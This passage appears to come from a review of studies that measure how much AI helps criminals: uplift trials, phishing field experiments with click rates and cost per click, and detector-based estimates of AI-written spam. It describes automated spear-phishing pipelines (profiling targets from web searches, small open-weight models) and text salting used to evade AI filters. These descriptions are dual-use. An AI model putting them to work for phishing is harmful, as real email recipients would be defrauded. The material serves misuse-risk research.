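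The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was in a task where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But attendance comes after randomisation, so the people who stayed in each group may no longer be comparable.

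Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

The study also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. For an attacker with no deadline, that progress could matter more than the tiny number who finished in eight weeks, though someone who stalls at a later step has still failed.

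Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI became less confident that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, which suggests that access alone wasn't the limiting factor.

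### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model and the researchers want to detect a doubling to 10%. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ depends on how strong the evidence must be (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). The first term is 7.85, the bracket is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 430 people per group.

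With 76 people in each group, a true doubling of the success rate would produce about four successes in one group and eight in the other. Chance alone typically shifts that gap by about three people in either direction, so a real doubling could easily go undetected.

The same formula shows how much depends on the baseline and on the standard of proof:

| Success rates | p-value threshold | Power | People per group |
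|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 0.05 | 80% | 432 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.05 | 95% | 715 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.005 | 80% | 733 |
| 5% and 25% | 0.05 | 95% | 77 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.05 | 80% | 40 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Their pilot work suggested 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be far harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which at such low rates is almost a doubling of the success rate.

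The trial does rule out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and detecting one from a 5% baseline takes about as many people as Hong and colleagues had. The upper end of the trial's interval is well below that. Whether this is reassuring depends on the crime, and a fivefold threshold would be far too lax for fraud, where a doubled success rate means twice as many victims.

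Large experiments are easier to run on phishing emails, since each extra recipient costs little. Researchers studying rare and difficult crimes will usually have to choose between an expensive sample and an easier task that may not represent the crime.

### Objections to a single yes-or-no outcome

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. Half had ChatGPT and the internet, and half had only the internet.

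The result depended heavily on the definition of success. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a ratio of 1.3. They fell to three and two if success also required the final chemical test to detect the intended product. The groups were too small for any of these ratios to mean much, and observers had also helped people who were stuck.

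Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers should base what an uplift study measures on an explicit description of the attacker. If the attacker is a lone amateur who wants to cause a disturbance, it may be enough to record whether the attempt worked. For someone who needs a certain quantity of a substance, the amount produced is a better measure. They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers could then see where AI helps and count the mistakes at each stage.

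Observing participants can show why they fail. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak kept telling people to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded some failures but not the reason for them. Knowing the reason might also suggest a safeguard, such as having the model refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain equipment.

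Measuring a single outcome can also miss the effect of persistence. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 1% of attempts and has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time. A model that doubles the success rate to 2% raises the eventual chance to about 67%. A trial with one attempt per person would measure an uplift of one percentage point, but this attacker's chance of eventually succeeding rises by nearly seventeen points.

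These are good reasons to measure more than one thing, but statistical power still matters. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and it can't learn that from ten people, however closely they are observed. Hong and colleagues fixed one main outcome in advance and also kept a step-by-step record to help explain it.

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues separated "generative" uplift, where people use the model to write a new plan, from "revisionist" uplift, where they use it to improve a plan they already have. The second may be closer to the position of an experienced criminal. They measured it by comparing the plans people wrote without the model on the first day with the revisions the same people made with the model on the second. But the group that never had the model took part only on the first day, so some of the improvement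 could have come from the extra day's work. A control group that also revised its plans would have separated the effect of the extra day from the effect of the model.

### Volunteers, moving baselines and old models

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000, so few could have detected a doubling of a low success rate. Three of the 16 were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

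Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they use students or professionals with different motives, which could make their estimates of uplift too high or too low. An experienced fraudster already has contacts and working methods, so a model may help them less than it helps a student. But the fraudster may also be more patient and better at getting what they want from a model. Familiarity with AI also matters. One practitioner expected complete beginners to show little uplift at first and more after six months of practice.

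A trial also covers only the route its designers chose. A model that doesn't help with one method of attack may still help with another. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which an attacker would have to do.

Models also change while a study is being designed and run. One practitioner found that the same public model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. The results came out the following February, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

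Control groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Hong and colleagues handled this well. Only four of the 76 people in their internet group admitted using AI to study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Blocking AI keeps the comparison clean, but it makes the control group less realistic, because most people's ordinary tools now include AI, and criminals' presumably do too.

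The right control group depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A company about to release a model needs to know what that model adds to those already available, whereas a government that wants to know how much AI overall has helped criminals needs a control group without AI. The forum post *Cyborg evals* proposes the first kind of study, in which people using the current generation of models are the control group for people using the next.

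Such comparisons are practical, but they can hide a gradual increase. If each of five generations multiplied success by 1.3, no single release would look alarming, but together the five would nearly quadruple it. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. A control group without AI would reveal the total increase, but people willing to join one are becoming scarce. When the evaluation organisation METR surveyed software developers in its trials, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

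## Phishing campaigns: experiments on real recipients

Phishing is one of the few crimes that researchers can imitate closely enough to test on the people it targets. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails as training. The link leads to a harmless page that explains the trick, and a server records the click. Researchers can run a randomised trial of a whole campaign by sending different versions of the email to randomly chosen groups. The recipients read the email in their own inboxes on an ordinary working day, without knowing it is fake.

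The usual measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in the email. The scripted fraud tests had no comparable measure because they had no victims.

Much research on AI phishing still doesn't involve sending emails to anyone. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, generated about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people and compared them with real phishing messages, partly by asking human raters, but sent none of them. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the US to judge messages that they knew were fake. They chose a survey because sending emails that named a colleague and a shared project would have put real workplaces at risk. Ratings like these can help explain why an email convinces people, but they don't measure how many people would click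 on it.

### Two earlier experiments

The best-known click rates come from a small study. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities with flyers, mailing lists and a $5 gift card. The volunteers thought they would get targeted marketing emails, and learned about the phishing only afterwards. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of about 25:

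| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched, written and sent by an AI tool | 54% |
| The same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

The AI emails were spear phishing (phishing tailored to the recipient). The tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

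The AI emails clearly did better than the toned-down spam. In groups this small, 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The evidence that AI performed "on par with human experts" is much weaker. Equal click rates in groups of 25 are compatible with a true difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts had also written just one well-aimed email, an invitation to join a research project, which went to everyone in their group, while the AI emails were tailored to each recipient.

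The two figures are now quoted without these details. Microsoft gives 54% as the click-through rate for AI-automated phishing, against 12% for "standard attempts". *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies, cites the same pair as an industry finding about AI-enabled phishing operations. Both figures match the results of Heiding and colleagues, so they very likely come from that study's 101 volunteers rather than from a criminal campaign.

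In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger sample of 9,129 public university employees, including student workers. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account. A communications professional and GPT-4 followed the same instructions, each writing one email for each of three scenarios. The researchers lightly edited the professional's emails so that each pair matched in sender, subject, degree of personalisation and urgency. They recorded whether recipients clicked the link and whether they then entered data on the page it opened.

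| Scenario | Clicked: human / AI | Entered data: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks about professional development | 21.7% / 21.3% | 10.6% / 11.1% |
| Reserving glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% / 10.3% | 2.5% / 4.2% |
| Offer of a remote job | 4.5% / 4.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% / 12.2% | 4.8% / 5.4% |

The AI had a clear lead in clicks only with the eclipse email. Each side wrote just one email per scenario, so even that lead could reflect one good email rather than AI writing in general. The scenario affected clicks far more than the author did. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote it.

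All of these emails were templates, so Bethany and colleagues could not test what individual tailoring adds. Heiding and colleagues tailored their emails, but to only about 50 people.

### The experiment in Braunschweig

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026) tested individually tailored emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training. Staff could not opt out, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could face consequences at work.

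The researchers started from email addresses, as an attacker would. Web searches found public information linked to 4,010 of them. The other 3,731 people could not get a personalised email, because there was nothing to base it on. The researchers split them at random between a generic email written by a human and a generic email written by AI. The 4,010 people with public information fell into three groups:

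- 100 people, chosen at random, got an email that a researcher had personalised by hand.
- 600 people, also chosen at random, got one of the two generic emails.
- The remaining 3,310 people got an email that AI had personalised.

The researchers produced the personalised AI emails with a chain of open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which they ran on their own hardware because a secretive attacker would do the same. For each address, the models extracted facts from the first five search results, wrote a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and composed the email. However, the researchers used a closed model, GPT-4o, to create the training examples for the email-writing model.

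GPT-4o also wrote the generic AI email, an invitation to a staff survey. The generic human email was a password notice adapted from the university's earlier training. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 emails personalised by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. These emails used the same invented senders as the AI's.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
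|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% rate is clicks divided by emails sent, while the other three rates are based on emails delivered. On the same basis, it would be 10.4%.

The human author did more than twice as well as the AI. With only 99 recipients, the true rate for that author's emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of this range is well above the AI's rate. This seems to contradict Heiding and colleagues' finding that AI equalled the experts. There are at least two possible reasons. The Braunschweig author tailored every email, whereas the experts in the earlier study sent everybody the same template. The Braunschweig models were also much smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has yet had a leading model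 and a human each write tailored emails to a large group, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

Czybik and colleagues treat the click rate for human-written messages as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. The rate is a useful benchmark but not really a bound, because the human writer had only seven minutes per recipient, and a model that reads quickly and writes well could plausibly beat a rushed expert. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per person to do by hand what their tool did automatically.

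### Does personalisation almost triple the click rate?

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, giving a factor of 2.74. This matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including those written by hand, divided by the rate for all generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives the factor as "three times" in its headline and 2.4 in its text. The 2.4 corresponds to the personalised AI emails compared with the generic human-written email.

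These factors all share a weakness, because everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none. The two groups may well use email differently. A professor with a web page gets many invitations from strangers, and someone with no online presence may rarely open a university account. The delivery reports support this. Of the generic emails sent to people without public information, 79% of the AI ones and 88% of the human ones arrived, compared with 96% of the personalised AI emails. Public information was not randomly assigned, so the headline comparison is not randomised.

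The experiment does contain a randomised comparison, thanks to the 600 people with public information who got generic emails. The full breakdown is in an appendix to the paper:

| Email | Clicks among people with public information | Clicks among people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | – |
| Generic, AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, human | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

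Among people with public information, the personalised AI emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks per delivered email as the generic AI email, 2.1 times as many as the generic human email, and 1.8 times as many as the two generic emails combined. The first two ratios change little when calculated per email sent, at 1.7 and 2.1.

These estimates are imprecise because they rest on 18 and 14 clicks. The 95% confidence interval is 0.96 to 2.4 for the comparison with the generic AI email, which just includes no effect, and 1.2 to 3.5 for the comparison with the generic human email. Combining the generic emails narrows the interval to between 1.2 and 2.5. The personalised emails therefore very probably did work better, but a near-tripling is outside the combined range. They produced about 4.5 extra clicks per 100 delivered emails, compared with about six based on the headline rates.

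Two earlier training campaigns at the same university give some support to the smaller estimate. In 2024, generic password emails drew click rates of 5.3% from academic staff and 7.0% from other staff. The personalised AI emails had click rates 1.5 to 2 times as high. The comparison is rough because the campaigns took place at different times and staff may have become more careful.

Randomisation made the groups of recipients comparable, but their emails differed in topic as well as personalisation. The personalised emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, while the generic ones were about a password and a staff survey. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, changing the scenario alone made a fourfold difference. Some of the gain in Braunschweig may therefore come from choosing a more tempting topic, which an attacker could also do with a generic email. A cleaner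 test would send everyone an invitation to the same conference and add personal details to half of the emails.

This matters more for the university's defences than for an attacker, who gets the topic, the sender and the details together. If the personal details are the main reason the emails succeed, removing them from staff pages would help, but if a plausible invitation is enough, removing them would achieve very little.

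### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of their AI-written profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for people with long profiles. The researchers had expected richer profiles to make the emails more effective.

People with long profiles and people with short profiles both clicked on generic emails 5.5% of the time. This suggests that prominent academics aren't simply more careful, though the evidence is weak because there were only ten such clicks in each group. Personalisation more than doubled clicks among people with short profiles but added almost nothing among people with long ones.

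The researchers attribute this to the models handling long profiles badly. They say that a model given little information repeated the few facts it had, while a model given more paraphrased and wrote less specifically about the person. Their measurements point in this direction, but some of the differences are tiny. For example, the median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others.

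Other studies make the explanation more plausible. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that the emails they generated typically included only one or two real details about the target, and most of the rest were invented. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, each additional level of workplace detail raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, but details that were wrong, vague or out of place made them suspicious. A weak model has more opportunities to make such mistakes when it is given a lot of material. If this is what happened in Braunschweig, the protection a long profile seemed to offer will probably disappear as models improve.

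### Cost per click

The hand-written emails took 700 minutes and produced 24 clicks, so each click cost about 29 minutes of an expert's time. The automated system generated emails for all 4,010 addresses for about $120, of which $100 was the estimated cost of renting a graphics processor for 50 hours and $20 was for web searches. This is three cents an email. The 3,310 emails that the researchers sent therefore cost about $99 and drew 330 clicks, or 30 cents a click. (Elsewhere the paper budgets $150 for these emails, which would make it 45 cents.)

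To match 30 cents a click, the human author would have had to work for about 62 cents an hour. Heiding and colleagues use an average US wage of $34.55 an hour in their calculations. At that wage, a click from the hand-written emails would cost $16.80. At the Russian wage they use, $5.47 an hour, it would cost $2.66.

The automated system is also faster. In 700 minutes, one graphics processor could have produced about 930 emails, which would draw about 93 clicks at the observed rate. That is nearly four times as many clicks as the human author got, even though each AI email was less than half as effective. In Murray and colleagues' terms, the efficacy uplift over a human expert is below one, but the volume uplift more than compensates.

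These figures exclude the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimated that their own tool took 260 hours to develop, worth about $16,000. If the Braunschweig system had cost the same, it would have become cheaper than the human author only after about 980 clicks at the US wage, or 6,800 at the Russian one. An attacker who buys or copies a ready-made tool would break even much sooner. Czybik and colleagues think their system would be easy to reproduce, and decided not to publish the code.

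Without AI, a criminal with thousands of addresses would probably have sent everyone the same email, at almost no cost per copy, so an expert who writes every email by hand is also the wrong counterfactual for most attackers. Compared with sending that generic email, personalising 1,000 delivered emails costs about $30 and brings in about 45 extra clicks, or roughly 66 cents per extra click. This is still very cheap, but more than twice the average cost per click.

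Cost per click is a poor guide when the attacker needs only one victim. Suppose a single click is enough to get into a company's network, and the attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently whether to click. At the click rates for people with public information about them, the chance of at least one click is about 70% with a generic email, 89% with a personalised AI email and over 99% with a hand-written one. With 100 employees, even the generic email almost always gets a click. Better emails matter most when there are few targets, which is also when writing by hand is practical.

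Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits and concluded that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In their model, the revenue from an email is the click rate, times the share of clicks that lead to a payment, times $136 per payment. They subtract computing costs and the value of the attacker's time. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is their middle assumption, a click rate of 54% brings in $1.72 per email.

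The result depends heavily on that click rate. At the 10% seen in Braunschweig, the revenue falls to about 32 cents, less than the model's 58-cent cost for one minute of work at the US wage. The attack would then lose money in the US but still be profitable at the Russian wage, or for anyone whose system needs no human attention. The factor of 50 is therefore not suitable as a general estimate.

### What a click rate leaves out

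In both large experiments, the university let the emails past its spam filters. This biases the click rate upwards as an estimate of a real attack's success, because filters stop most ordinary phishing. At the university studied by Bethany and colleagues, automatic systems detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while 934 got through and caused an incident.

The bias may be small for the Braunschweig emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran them through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. However, they add that the senders' names would have been a reliable signal once a filter was set to check them.

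Better filters might catch more phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and it identified 97% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and users would find it hard to tolerate a filter that blocked even 1% of genuine mail.

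In a real campaign, once one employee recognises and reports a phishing email, the security team can also delete it from everyone else's inbox. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues removed 40,944 phishing emails after delivery in 90 days. An approved exercise can run without such deletions, which is another reason to expect fewer clicks in a real attack. Thousands of identical emails are easier to find and delete than thousands of different ones, so the experiments may understate the advantage of personalisation in this respect.

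Prior warning works in the opposite direction. A week before the first emails, everyone in Braunschweig got a message announcing the exercise, with links to training material. Czybik and colleagues cite another field experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them, and they reasonably conclude that their own click rates are too low. But the warning may also have exaggerated the gain from personalisation. The generic human email closely resembled those in earlier training, so the warning may have protected people against it more than against an unfamiliar invitation.

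Czybik and colleagues also limited the simulated attacker by choosing small models that could run on a single processor. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. An attacker today could use much stronger models, including open-weight ones, so the 10% probably understates what automated emails can now achieve.

Which way the setting biases the results is less clear. All three experiments took place at or around universities, where an invitation from a stranger at another institution is normal. An accountant might find such an email odd, but might also fall for a fake invoice that an academic would ignore. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails, which probably made them more willing to click. But only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity, such as claiming the gift card, so some of those who didn't click may never have seen the email.

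The largest omission in click rates is what happens after the click. The attacker still has to get a password or a payment, and may meet further obstacles such as a second login step or a bank's checks. Bethany and colleagues measured the first of these stages and found that 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked (44%) went on to enter data. The share was about the same for human and AI emails, which gives some support for comparing them by click rate. But it ranged from 23% for the job offer to 50% for the supervisor's request, so two campaigns with equal click rates could produce very different numbers of stolen passwords.

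Nobody in these experiments lost money, so the number of clicks that would have led to a payment can only be guessed. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often phishing clicks lead to payments, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate businesses' websites become customers, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. At those rates, the 330 clicks in Braunschweig would have produced between two and 26 paying victims. Estimating the total harm would also require knowing how many such phishing emails criminals send, which researchers can only learn from real malicious mail.

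## Prevalence: estimating how much malicious material is AI-written

The prevalence of AI-written text in a corpus of malicious emails is the share of those emails that AI wrote. Emails carry no reliable record of how they were written, so researchers run a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and count the emails it flags. This count is only a first estimate, because detectors miss some AI-written emails and flag some human-written ones.

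### Correcting a detector's count

The detection rate is the share of AI-written emails that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. Together with the true share of AI-written emails, they determine how many emails the detector flags overall:

share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

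true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the false alarms, and the division corrects for the AI-written emails that the detector missed. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector catches 75% of AI-written emails. For two invented corpora, each with two possible false positive rates, the formula gives these results:

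| Share flagged | False positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 52% |
| 40% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% |

The assumed false positive rate hardly affects the estimate for the first corpus, but for the second, assuming 2% when the real rate is 8% makes the estimate almost four times too high. When humans wrote nearly all of the emails, even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Low estimates of prevalence are therefore the most suspect.

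A wrong detection rate changes both estimates by the same proportion. If the detector catches only 50% of AI emails and false positives stay at 2%, the estimates rise from 52% to 79% and from 11% to 17%. Researchers who only want a minimum can ignore missed emails, which can only make the true share higher than the estimate, but they still need to account for false positives.

Even a very large corpus leaves the prevalence estimate uncertain, because researchers also have to measure the false positive rate, often on a much smaller sample. With 100,000 emails, chance shifts a flagged share of 10% by only about 0.2 percentage points. But if the researchers find 10 false alarms among 500 human-written emails, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%, and the 11% estimate could be anywhere from 9% to 12%.

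Trends in prevalence are somewhat safer to estimate than its level in any one month, because subtracting one month's estimate from another's cancels the false positive rate in the numerator, provided that rate was the same in both months.

### Half of spam and a seventh of business email compromise

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is the first large-scale measurement of AI use in real email attacks. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They analyzed spam separately from business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

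The researchers couldn't know for certain who had written any particular email, but they reasoned that people had almost certainly written those sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any earlier email that a detector flags is therefore a false positive. This is a good way to calibrate a detector, meaning to measure its error rates on texts whose authorship is known, because the test emails are real spam and fraud, and a false positive rate measured on student essays might not apply to them.

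The detection rate is harder to calibrate, because nobody has a collection of criminal emails that AI is known to have written. Hao and colleagues instead used language models to generate a varied set. Real attackers may use other models or edit the results by hand, so a detector could miss more of the attackers' emails than of the researchers'. In that case, the true share of malicious emails written by AI would be higher than the estimate.

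Hao and colleagues ran three detectors on the corpus, and all three showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after the launch of ChatGPT, especially in spam. Using the most precise detector, whose flags were most likely to be right, the researchers conservatively estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise emails.

Because three detectors agree, the rise is very unlikely to be a quirk of one program. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the exact levels, since all three could mistake a new style of human writing for AI text. Such a mistake would distort the 14% estimate for business email compromise more than the 51% estimate for spam. With the invented error rates used above (75% detection and 2% false positives), the detectors would have to flag about 12% and 39% of the emails to produce these estimates. If the false positive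 rate had since risen to 8%, the same flags would imply a true share of only 6% for business email compromise, but still 47% for spam.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* attributes the gap between the two figures to the precision that business email compromise requires. These attacks typically ask a senior person, such as a chief financial officer, for a particular payment. The explanation is plausible because a criminal who writes a few short messages to carefully chosen people saves little time by automating the writing.

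### Polished and reworded emails

A detector analyzes only the finished text. A spammer who drafts an email and asks a model to correct the English may trigger the same flag as one who has the model write the whole email, so "AI-written" in these estimates covers both.

Hao and colleagues found evidence of this kind of polishing. According to Barracuda, the AI emails were more formal than the human ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language. The two groups did not differ significantly in urgency, the pressure to act immediately that fraudsters often use. Wei Hao, the lead author, concluded in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies.

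Some of the difference in style may come from the detector. If it treats correct, formal English as a sign of AI, the emails it flags will be correct and formal whoever wrote them. This objection applies less to the finding on urgency, which is also more directly relevant to tactics.

The researchers also found groups of spam emails that looked like reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement to see which does better. But the emails don't show whether the attackers compared results. An attacker who only wanted to evade filters, which can easily match identical copies, would produce the same variants.

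Rewording also affects what the 51% means, because the figure is a share of emails, not of spammers. Suppose nine spammers each send 1,000 hand-written emails, and a tenth spammer uses AI to send 9,000. AI has then written half the emails, although only one spammer in ten uses it. Removing duplicates would widen this gap. If each of the nine had sent the same text 1,000 times, only nine of their emails would remain, along with all 9,000 reworded ones.

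### Company counts from under 5% to 86%

The study's data end in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Asaf Cidon, another co-author, said in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that the team had found no entirely new forms of AI trickery, but suspected that scammers might by then be using some. The more recent figures come from security companies and differ widely.

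Hoxhunt, which trains staff to recognise phishing, says AI-generated phishing made up less than 5% of the attacks it observed for most of 2025, then increased 14-fold late in the year (Expert Insights, *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*, 2026). KnowBe4, which sells similar training, found some use of AI in nearly 86% of the phishing campaigns it detected over six months (The Register, *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4*, 2026).

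| Source | Period | Unit | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | April 2025 | Spam emails | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | April 2025 | Business email compromise | At least 14% |
| Hoxhunt, in Expert Insights | Most of 2025 | Phishing attacks | Under 5% |
| KnowBe4, in The Register | Six months to April 2026 | Phishing campaigns | Nearly 86% |

These estimates could all be true at once. Spam is mostly bulk advertising and crude fraud, and attackers may gain less from AI when they are copying a bank's standard notice. "Some use of AI" is a much looser test than an AI-written email, because a campaign could meet it with only an AI-generated image or web page. Each company also sees only what reaches its own customers.

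Hoxhunt's 14-fold increase is hard to interpret without the starting point. If the share itself rose 14-fold, it could have gone from 1% to 14%, or from just below 5% to nearly 70%. A jump that large within a few months could reflect a real change in how criminals work, one very large campaign, or an update to the company's method of recognising AI. Calibrating the series on old emails, as Hao and colleagues did, would help rule out a change in method.

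Researchers can also ask insiders whether they use language models. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues) reports an insider investigation of crime syndicates in Southeast Asia, which found that language models were increasing the scale and quality of text-message scams. Insiders know whether they used a model, so this evidence doesn't depend on a detector. It also covers conversations that last for weeks or months and never appear in a corpus of emails. But the insiders researchers can reach are not a random sample of scammers, so their accounts can't be used to estimate what percentage of scam messages are AI-written.

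### Caught mail, delivered mail and ordinary mail

The corpus used by Hao and colleagues contains only emails that Barracuda caught. AI's share may be quite different among the emails that reach people, which are the most harmful.

The AI-written share of the emails a filter catches can differ widely from the share among those it delivers. Suppose criminals send 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written emails, and a filter stops 70% of the AI emails and 90% of the human ones. The caught mail contains 700 AI emails out of 1,600, or 44%, while the delivered mail contains 300 out of 400, or 75%. If the two rates are swapped, so that the filter stops more of the AI emails, AI accounts for 56% of the caught mail and 25% of the delivered mail.

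Cidon thinks polished English probably helps emails evade spam filters, which would make the study's figures too low for delivered mail. The distortion would be small if the filter relied mostly on the sender's address and the links, because it would then catch AI and human emails at similar rates.

Barracuda's customers are not typical of the world's email users either, since most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) was unusually careful to describe the study as a limited analysis based on data from a single source. AI's share could be higher elsewhere if criminals use it to write in languages they don't speak, or lower if fewer of them use it.

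A more basic difficulty is that legitimate writing has also changed since 2022. Mimecast, another email security company, trained a detector and tested it on data that included 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 synthetic texts. It then applied the detector to email in general and found that AI-written messages were increasing there too. The rising share of AI-written spam could therefore partly reflect spammers adopting the same tools as everyone else. To find out whether criminals use AI more than other people do, researchers would have to run the same detector on legitimate email from the same months.

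The change also makes calibration on old emails less reliable every year. People may pick up phrases from the AI text they read, which would make the false positive rate higher now than in 2022. A fraudster may also copy a genuine notice that a company wrote with AI. A detector would be right to flag the copy as AI-written, even though the fraudster didn't use a model to make it.

Attackers can also interfere with the measurement. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes emails containing hidden, harmless text meant to confuse filters. A detector that processed the hidden text along with the visible message would score them together, even though they may have different authors.

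### When a higher share means more victims

Suppose the number of malicious emails stays the same, AI writes a share s of them, and an AI email is r times as likely to succeed as a human one. Compared with a world in which people wrote all the emails, the number of victims changes by this factor:

1 + s × (r − 1)

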